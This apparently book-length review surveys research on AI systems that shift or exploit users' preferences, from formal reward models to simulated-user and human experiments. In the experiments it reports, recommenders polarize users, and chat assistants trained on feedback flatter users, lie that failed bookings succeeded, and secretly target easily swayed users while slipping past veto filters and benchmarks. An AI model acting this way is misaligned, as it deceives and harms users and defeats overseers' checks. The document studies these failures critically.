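*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set of cognitive states the person might be in, covering preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges the system. Each state has its own reward function, and the transition rule describes how an action changes both the person and the world. Every version of the person can score every action, so someone can have a view now about how the system should treat them after they have changed.

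### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Bob scores the two actions differently depending on which outlook he has.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
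| Believing Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, as a recommender does when it learns from clicks. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still has his original outlook. Each later one scores +100 because by then he is a believer. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for doing nothing.

| Steps (H) | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
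|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob scores higher whenever H exceeds 2. Yet the original Bob would score ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, while the Bob who has come to believe them would score them at +1,000, so the two disagree about which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that could come about.

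The paper uses the same scores and transitions in another story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energized she is glad of it and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the changed Diana and the unchanged Bob, so no rule based only on the scores and transitions can give the answer they want in both cases. A complete description would, in principle, include whatever makes the two cases different, but a company would have to learn that information from people's ratings, which may look the same in both.

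Even if the scores are right, a defender of counting current wants can conclude that Bob is better off as a believer only by assuming that a point of satisfaction is worth the same for original Bob and believing Bob. That assumption is hard to establish. The paper illustrates the difficulty with another example, in which a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once the person has been influenced, those scores rise to 25 and 20, so both versions would rather be left alone. But over ten steps, influencing the person until the last step and then stopping gives a total of 185 points, while leaving them alone gives 50. A system that adds up current satisfaction would therefore choose a course that neither version of the person wants.

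### Eight ways to count changing wants

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. They assume the designer already knows everything the person could come to want and how each of the system's actions would change what the person wants, so the failures below do not come from poor data.

| Objective | Whose wants count | Influence it can reward | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
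| Real-time | The person's wants at each step | Making the person easier to please | Turns Bob into a believer |
| Final | The person's wants at the end, applied to every step | Anything that makes the person approve in retrospect | Ignores earlier objections, and turns Bob into a believer even when H is 1 |
| Initial | The person's wants at the start | Keeping those wants in place, or changing them if that serves the first goal | Can lock wants in, or make the later person miserable |
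| Natural shifts | The wants the person would have had at each step without the system | Whatever those wants favor | Cannot aim for anything better than the change that would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Current wants, provided they develop as they would have without the system | None | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic | Current wants, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait | Misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
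| Privileged | One set of wants that the designer considers correct | Whatever those wants favor | Someone has to decide which wants are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Only changes that no version thinks worse than inaction | Any one version can veto a change |

The last objective selects a policy that is both unambiguously desirable (UD) and Pareto efficient. A policy is UD if every version of the person thinks it at least as good as the system doing nothing. It is Pareto efficient if no other UD policy would suit one version better without suiting another worse. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either. With Bob, it may do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026)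 object in *Constructive Alignment* that this rule would often lead to inaction in real life, and Carroll and colleagues also consider its caution its main drawback.

Among existing training methods, recommenders trained to maximize clicks over a whole series of recommendations come closest to the real-time objective. The usual way of training a chatbot on human comparisons resembles the final one, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them. The match is looser if paid raters judge other people's conversations, because training then rewards the chatbot for influencing the raters, and its effect on users is indirect. The match is closer when a company trains on hearts or thumbs-ups from the users themselves.

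### Holding people to their first wants

Scoring everything by what a person wanted at the start removes one incentive to change what they want, but others remain. The system would gain nothing by making Bob easier to please, because his later opinions would not count.

If Bob is already a believer when the company learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he later begins to doubt them, to restore his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user named Charlie, who initially approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

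Lock-in can involve actively preventing change. In an example based on the cooking video game Overcooked, a person and a robot share a kitchen. The person at first enjoys only carrying finished soups to the counter, but comes to like whatever job they do, and delivering a single onion would move their preference halfway towards onions. A robot that tries to satisfy the person's initial preferences has a reason to keep them from ever delivering an onion, even when the onion would help the team. A robot that tries to satisfy their current preferences has a reason to block the plates until they start delivering onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who likes onions has more to enjoy.

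Retraining the reward model does not necessarily end lock-in. By the time the company asks Bob again, he may say that he wants more conspiracy theories. The new reward model will then match the old one, much as retraining changes nothing at a stable point.

Optimizing for people's initial wants can also lead them to lose those wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate it. Under an objective based on his initial wants, the assistant should get him writing and keep him writing, even though he would then score every further step at −10. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, because Derek would have kept wanting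 to be a poet without the assistant. Under the real-time objective, which did badly with Bob, the assistant would leave Derek alone.

Whether the assistant would be wronging Derek depends on whether a desire still counts after the person has lost it. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford philosophy talk, separates desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Derek might want to be a poet only as long as he keeps wanting it, or he might want it regardless of how he later feels. In the first case, his ambition gives the assistant no reason to continue once he hates the work. The second case is harder, but the talk argues that even people who define well-being as getting what one wants must deny that satisfying a lost desire adds to it. Parfit likewise held that we have no reason to fulfill desires we no longer care about, although Luper doubts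 the argument in *Past Desires and the Dead*. If Parfit is right, scoring by initial wants is mistaken whenever the person has really moved on. But under the same principle, the system should ignore what original Bob wanted once he had become a believer, so the principle needs some exception for changes that the system itself caused.

### Would a shorter horizon help?

Bob's system gains from influencing him only when it plans at least three steps ahead, so a designer might try to remove the incentive by shortening its planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon affects influence in three ways, not all in the same direction.

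A short horizon limits what a system can learn to do. If getting someone addicted takes 50 steps, a system trained with a 10-step horizon cannot discover how.

A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence the person, because changing someone usually lowers the score at first and raises it only later. The paper considers models in which the person has two possible sets of wants, nothing is random, and the change is permanent. It proves that if the best average score per step is higher after the change than without it, then influence is the best policy under the real-time objective beyond some horizon. The loss happens once but the gain recurs at every later step, so even a tiny advantage is enough if the system plans far enough ahead. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points and then adds one extra point per step breaks even after 1,000 steps.

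The third effect favors long horizons. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses users' trust later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will always choose the headline, while one that optimizes further ahead accounts for the lost trust and will avoid the headline. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a horizon long enough to include the trust lost to clickbait may also be long enough for the system to benefit from getting people addicted.

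The effects can combine, as in one of the paper's constructed examples. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, dropping by one point each step even below zero. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence the user.

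It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender predicts how long a user will stay after each video it might show, then shows the video with the highest prediction. How long the user stays depends on what the recommender shows later, and each retraining updates the predictions to match its latest behavior. Alternating between updating the predictions and choosing the videos that score highest is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the predictions were accurate and the environment didn't change, the recommender would end up with the same policy as a system that planned the whole session. Real services don't fully meet either condition, so the example shows only that a system designed to choose one video at a time may still act as if it planned ahead.

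These results concern the best possible policy, which a real system may never find because its data or training is limited. Whether trained systems find such policies has to be tested in experiments.

### Influence, persuasion, education and manipulation

So far "influence" has been a neutral word. In Carroll and colleagues' definition, a policy influences a person if it makes their wants develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Both a good mathematics tutor and a service that gets people hooked on gossip fit this definition. It also covers side effects from which the system gains nothing.

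Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review definitions of manipulation and find four elements in them: an incentive to influence the person, intent, covertness and harm. Theorists disagree about which of these are necessary.

The review itself leans towards requiring manipulation to be covert, which helps to separate it from persuasion and coercion. If people know that someone is trying to influence them and accept it, they are being persuaded. If they know but do not accept it, they are being coerced, typically because the other party has left them only one acceptable option. Manipulation works because the person does not fully realize what is happening. It includes deception, which is deliberately causing someone to believe what one thinks is false, but it can also use the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane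 could mention some recent crashes.

Education may change a person more than any of these, but people often ask for it. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the preferences they have. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character do not have this problem. The boundary is not sharp, because a student cannot fully know in advance what a course will lead them to care about.

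Some researchers think manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) give the example of a guilt trip, whose target may see exactly what is going on and still give in. They treat covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation. Ashton and Franklin, whose test is whether the person gave permission, also think people can be manipulated while knowing how the manipulation works.

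Harm raises a similar difficulty. Making donation the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would say that bypassing people's judgment is itself a harm.

### Does manipulation require intent?

The information ethicist Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds a less demanding view, on which people can manipulate others without realizing it, as long as they are pursuing some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

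Applying either view to software requires a definition of intent that does not depend on consciousness. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. Under Ashton's definition, which is modeled on criminal law, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

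One argument for requiring intent is that accidents would otherwise count as manipulation. For example, a system that tries random actions while learning may once do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its score, then never do it again. But requiring intent is difficult in practice, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and a language model's picture of the world, if it has one, is hard to extract from its internal workings. One possible test is to change how people respond to the system. If it then switches tactics in a way that preserves its influence, that influence is unlikely to be due to chance.

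The law has other ways to address the problem. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI system based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. The last resembles negligence, which depends on whether someone should have foreseen the harm. Under financial law, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

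Whether an assistant intended to change what its users want matters much less for preference learning than for assigning blame, because the users' ratings reflect the change either way. A company that excludes only intentional influence from its data will still learn from preferences that the assistant changed unintentionally.

### What people want to want

If neither a person's earlier wants nor their later ones can settle the matter, one option is to ask the person which they would rather have. The answer is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. People can also wish they liked something they dislike. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so much good food contains them. A recommender that followed only the dislike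 would never suggest a mushroom dish, even though gradually teaching the author to enjoy mushrooms would be a favor.

People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone may be happy to come to love opera by listening to it, but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct mistakes, such as a taste for 1970s musicals inferred from one unusual evening.

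Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users questions such as how much time they would like to spend on it next month and, later, whether they approve of a change that has happened. A company that earns money from users' time has an obvious reason not to act on the first answer. The second question has the same problem as the final-wants objective, because Bob would approve of the change once he had come to believe.

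Meta-preferences are supposed to be more stable than ordinary preferences. The sight of a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could try to change the user's meta-preferences first, and the user would then consent to changes to their other preferences. It is unknown how easily a system could do this.

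Meta-preferences shouldn't always take priority either. Franklin and colleagues note that a weak wish about what one wants should not automatically override a strong want. They also argue that the popular idea of serving a person's idealized preferences, those they would have with full information and time to reflect, doesn't avoid the issue. It assumes that people want the preferences they form in calm reflection to take priority, but some feel that their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments.

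Kanwal and Tran use the term differently, for five limits on what a system may do to a person while trying to improve their life. The system should not set the person's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, shift their wants too far or too fast, or make the factual beliefs behind those wants less accurate. It should leave the person satisfied with what happened when they look back on it, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Designers would impose these limits rather than learn them from each user, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that other choices are possible. The limits are meant to work together. For example, Bob would look back on his conspiracy theories with satisfaction, but they would fail the limit on factual beliefs.

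### Limits on the size and speed of change

The third of these limits is the easiest to state precisely. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected wants under the system with their expected wants under a baseline, which stands for how the person would otherwise have developed. The distance between the two at time t is the gap. The system must satisfy two conditions:

sum of all gaps ≤ B, and gap at each time ≤ δ

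B is a total budget for influence, and δ is a cap that applies at every step. In the earlier video service, the pull was 0.5 and users originally wanted 10 clips a day. Suppose that this original number is the baseline, B is 15, and δ is 8.

| Round | Clips wanted | Gap from baseline of 10 | Total of gaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 8.75 | 21.25 |

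The service stays within both limits for three rounds and breaks both in the fourth. To comply, it would have to show fewer clips than its users had come to want.

The formulas do not quite match their stated purpose. Kanwal and Tran introduce the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it restricts the size of the gap, however quickly the gap opened. A service that pushed users from 10 clips to 18 in a single round would satisfy it. A speed limit would apply to the change in the gap from one round to the next. The budget counts a lasting change again in every round. If the service raised the want to 15 in round 2 and held it there, it would exceed the budget in round 5, even though the want had not changed since round 2. And because the gap compares expected wants, a policy equally likely to push someone far in either of two opposite directions could produce no gap.

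The more basic objection is that the result depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline is a rival service whose users want 15 clips a day from the start. The gaps are then 5, 0, 2.5 and 3.75, which add up to 11.25, and the same service that broke both limits now satisfies both, although nothing about its users has changed.

No baseline is obviously right. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention random recommendations, a feed in order of posting, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Using the person's initial state would treat all change as suspect, including what someone learns from reading the news. Using the changes that would have happened without the system assumes those changes are acceptable, but they might have made the person more politically extreme. Carroll and other colleagues had earlier proposed estimating natural change from what would happen if users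 saw random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin object that this penalizes shifts that users welcome, and that causal analysis cannot tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline is a value judgment and should vary with the setting. For educational software, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's wants are already doing harm. Under that baseline, recovery from a gambling addiction would count as influence to be limited.

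## Training experiments with simulated users

Researchers train systems on simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people, to see whether the systems learn to influence users when doing so is rewarded. A simulated user's wants are numbers or written instructions, so researchers can often read them directly before and after training. They can also run the same users through several different systems, which is impossible with people. But researchers have to decide in advance how the users will respond, so these experiments measure only what a system learns to do with those responses, unlike the road-safety studies, which measured how drivers responded to a device.

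### Recommenders that were not meant to look ahead

In an early study, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a change in training method alone could lead a system to influence its users. A recommender's later predictions will be more accurate if its users become easier to predict. If training rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, the recommender should never learn to pursue that later gain.

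Krueger and colleagues first tested this with a simple game. At each step, a learner either cooperates, which loses it half a point now and earns it a full point at the next step, or defects, which does neither. A learner trained only on its current score should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating. Each learner still trained only on its current score, but the copying step favored learners whose own earlier cooperation had raised their scores.

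Cooperation also had a cause besides copying. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore future rewards. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so the delayed point from the earlier choice tends to arrive as it cooperates again, and it overestimates the reward from cooperating.

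The researchers then simulated a news service. When the recommender shows one type of user an article at the top of the page, users of that type become more interested in its topic. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions improved sooner. Users' interests changed faster and ended up further from where they began, and the mix of users also changed faster. In typical runs, a single type of user made up the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

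Krueger and colleagues designed their simulation so that users' interests would shift under any recommender. Their result is the extra shift under population-based training compared with ordinary training, which appeared only once the recommender's accuracy passed 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a learner's influence goes to another learner. This reduced cooperation to near its ordinary level in most configurations of the simple game, but it did not work in the news service.

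### Polarizing users to please them later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated five users for a recommender that was supposed to plan ahead. Each user sees 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is modeled as three probabilities, one for clicking on each type of post. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other types. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies of social media.

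The recommender was trained with a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. With a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out what the user liked. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. After that it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user had by then become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated four kinds of user not encountered in training in the same way.

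A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. If the strong-left user never changed, 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts raise the chance of a left-wing click to 75%. Those eight get 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22 get 16.5, for a total of about 17. If the chance rose only to 45%, the total would be under 11, and the recommender would get more clicks by not trying to change the user. The break-even point is about 51%.

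Whether polarizing users increases the recommender's reward therefore depends on a number that the experimenters chose. The result for the centrist user also depends on how that user was simulated. The recommender could not usefully shift this user, so it learned to show what the user already liked. Since the training was identical, this is good evidence that the recommender was exploiting its influence on the other users, but it doesn't show how many real people resemble the strong-left user.

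Deliberate polarization also gained little. A crude recommender that chose the first ten posts at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on polarization when a safer policy was nearly as good. It could equally mean that a company would lose little by ruling out polarizing policies. The comparison is slightly less clear because about three of the crude recommender's random posts would also have come from the opposing side.

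### Estimating and penalizing the shift

A real company doesn't know how its users' preferences change and has to estimate this from their clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether this is possible. In their simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle and drifts towards whatever would be convenient to like, given what the user expects to be shown. Users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which lets a recommender earn more engagement from them. The researchers say they chose a setup in which a recommender trained for long-term engagement would act on the incentive to move users towards those preferences.

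Each item a user chose received three scores: one based on the user's wants at the time, one on their initial wants, and one on the wants they would have developed under random recommendations. The penalized recommenders trained on all three scores with equal weight, and the others trained only on the first.

| Recommender | Score by wants at the time | Score by initial wants | Score by wants under random recommendations |
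|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement, but it did so by shifting users' preferences toward items they would originally have found worthless. Planning only one step ahead reduced this shift but didn't prevent it. Adding the penalty reduced the shift much more, but it also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of almost 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

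The penalized recommenders were bound to do better in the last two columns, because they had trained on those scores. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers fitted a model of the users to 7,500 records of what users had seen and chosen, then trained a penalized recommender entirely on that model. When they tested it on the original simulated users, it scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43, close to the scores of the recommender trained directly on those users.

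The fitted model was less reliable as a warning. It estimated that the long-term recommender without a penalty would score 1.28 by initial wants, but the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the penalized recommender higher, so a company using it would have seen the problem but underestimated it. The method also requires an assumption about how choices follow from wants. When Carroll and colleagues deliberately made that assumption somewhat wrong, the model's predictions remained fairly accurate.

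### Training an assistant on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from recommenders to chat assistants and used language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the assistant talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on these examples, then repeated the process with the new version.

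| Setting | What simulated users reward | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Not hearing that the booking has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | The good experience they have if they try it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
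| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist addicted to the lottery and considering selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed. Similar behavior emerged in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, so it was not limited to one model.

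Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always fails, and taking the risky action leads to better ratings. They aimed to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible settings and did not try to estimate how common it would be.

The users' preferences also do not change. Conversations last one or two turns, and the researchers call the behavior "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because it does not alter users in a deep or lasting way. The assistant learned to exploit how people rate replies, which differs from the preference shifts in the recommender experiments. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. The experiments therefore do not show whether an assistant would learn to change someone's preferences to earn a much later reward.

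### When only 2% of users are easy to influence

Most people in a therapy-style conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided these users into "gameable" users, who give good ratings to harmful replies, and users who don't. Even when only 2% were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

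The assistant told the two groups apart using background notes, similar to a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. In one follow-up test, the only clue was the user's favorite color. The assistant learned to target users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. In another, both groups began with identical notes and messages, so the assistant had to work out the difference from later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

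Half the users in these follow-up tests were gameable. If users aren't clearly labeled, the assistant may encourage one who isn't gameable and get a bad rating, a risk that matters more when gameable users are rare. The 2% result therefore depends partly on how clearly the notes identified the gameable users.

It may also depend on how the training selects examples. The paper describes ranking all of a round's conversations together and keeping the top 6.25% as positive examples. If conversations with the gameable 2% got the highest ratings, they could make up almost a third of those examples. Real feedback could give a small group similar weight. For example, Meta AI users rarely gave hearts, so the few who gave them freely could have strongly influenced what the chatbot learned.

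Paid raters are harder to target in this way, because an assistant usually has no information about who will judge its reply. The assistant can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but not tricks suited to a particular person.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

As a first safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, which show the assistant examples of good and bad replies. This did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the assistant's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a company relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

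The second was to have another language model veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, and none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned a tactic that the veto model was less able to detect. It discouraged people from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

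In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter was better at recognizing harmful replies and could identify most of them, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that the filter let through.

Public tests often failed to detect the change even without added safety data. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant's scores were no different from the original's. This makes sense if the harmful behavior depends on a cue missing from the test questions, such as a note that the user is gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, but only the company that trained the assistant can do this.

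The researchers also asked the assistant to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the user's situation made that hard to argue. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But they suggest that reading the reasoning would not reliably expose the problem.

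### Later experiments

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) covers similar advice and political settings, again with gameable and non-gameable users. Safety training reduced harmful behavior in some environments and increased it in others, depending on their design, which suggests that the earlier mixed results were not due to chance.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between competing texts, and the models learned from the winning texts. A separate model then checked the texts for five kinds of problem, such as false claims about a product. Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem.

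Some of the percentage increases reflect small absolute changes. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more pitches per thousand. The one exception to the increases was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular, so optimizing for approval may not explain every increase.

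El and Zou also checked one result with real people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience's rate was 55.9%. The match is close, but it concerns average preferences between two texts. The check did not test whether the descriptions misled anyone or changed what they wanted.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

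*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found the same strength and a serious weakness. In the study, 530 people talked with four versions of an assistant and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment, using a profile the person had provided two years earlier.

The simulated users put the four assistants in the same overall order as the real ones. But they picked the same favorite as the person they were imitating in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations, it matched their favorite only 40% of the time. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. List order also strongly influenced the simulated users, who ranked the first assistant best in 45% of trials and the last one best in 7%.

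Simulations may therefore predict which assistant people like on average more reliably than they predict which individuals an assistant could exploit. The experiment with 2% gameable users depends on predicting the individuals. For its result to apply outside the simulation, only a few real people need to behave like the gameable users, which is plausible. But the experiment cannot show how many do, or whether an assistant could identify them.

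Kirk and colleagues also compared how sycophancy developed in conversations with real and simulated users. When either a real user or the assistant became more flattering or agreeable, the other tended to follow at the next turn. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the assistant tended to become less so. A training experiment with simulated users could therefore miss an escalation that would occur with people. It could also show more sycophancy than would occur with people, because the simulated users averaged 3.4 on a ten-point sycophancy scale, compared with 1.2 for real users.

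Kirk and colleagues tested a fairly basic simulator, and better ones are in development. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes training simulators to write messages that are hard to tell from a real user's. Rewarding them for matching the content of the real message did not necessarily achieve this, and it is still unclear whether the simulators' reasoning resembles a person's. Even a simulator that passes for a real user in one conversation might be wrong about how six months with an assistant would change that user. Researchers would need to follow real people over the same period to check.

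## Experiments with people who use AI systems

Experiments with real participants measure the responses that a simulation has to assume, but they are usually short. Many of those below took a single sitting, and in the longest, participants used a system for about three months. They are therefore better at detecting changes in what people do or believe than changes in what they want.

### Likes meant for the recommender

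In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, people pressed the like and dislike buttons more often when they believed that the player relied on them. The player did not learn during the sessions and drew every song at random from the same pool, so the groups differed only in what they believed about it. Cen and colleagues analyzed the behavior of 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. In the second session, people who read that the player would give more weight to likes and dislikes rated 2.9 more songs than people who got no new information. Those who read that it would give more weight to listening time rated 3.0 fewer, although their instructions did not mention the buttons.

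The researchers also varied what participants had to gain. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half thought they were helping to study the general public's taste in music. The first group rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have used the session more to train the recommender than to enjoy the music. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands.

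If people rate songs to get better recommendations, a description of how the player learns should most affect those who expect recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. Some participants may have been doing what the experimenters seemed to want, or carrying over habits from services such as Spotify. The share of participants who said they behave strategically on real platforms, 47%, is also uncertain, because ChatGPT sorted their written answers ten times and its estimates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

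The participants' taste in music probably didn't change much in ten minutes, and any change would have affected all the groups alike. The groups therefore differed in behavior, not taste. Such differences could still mislead a company that compares two recommenders by counting likes. Cen and colleagues point out that people may click "like" more often under a recommender they like less, because they are trying to get better recommendations from it.

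### Learning a machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had one group of people teach a system, which then influenced another group. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers then classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

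The classifier exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", it showed a bias of 3 percentage points, the same as in its training data. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in a picture predicts the label, a classifier is right most often when it always guesses the more common label.

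Preference learning could exaggerate a slight majority in a similar way. Suppose raters choose brisk replies over warm ones 53% of the time. The standard comparison formula scores brisk replies only 0.12 points higher, which accurately reflects the raters' choices. But an assistant trained to get the highest score would write brisk replies every time, even though raters chose warm ones 47% of the time, unless the penalty for straying from its earlier version prevented this.

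In the last step, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. Before they used the classifier, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they used it, their first answer was "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they were not simply copying it.

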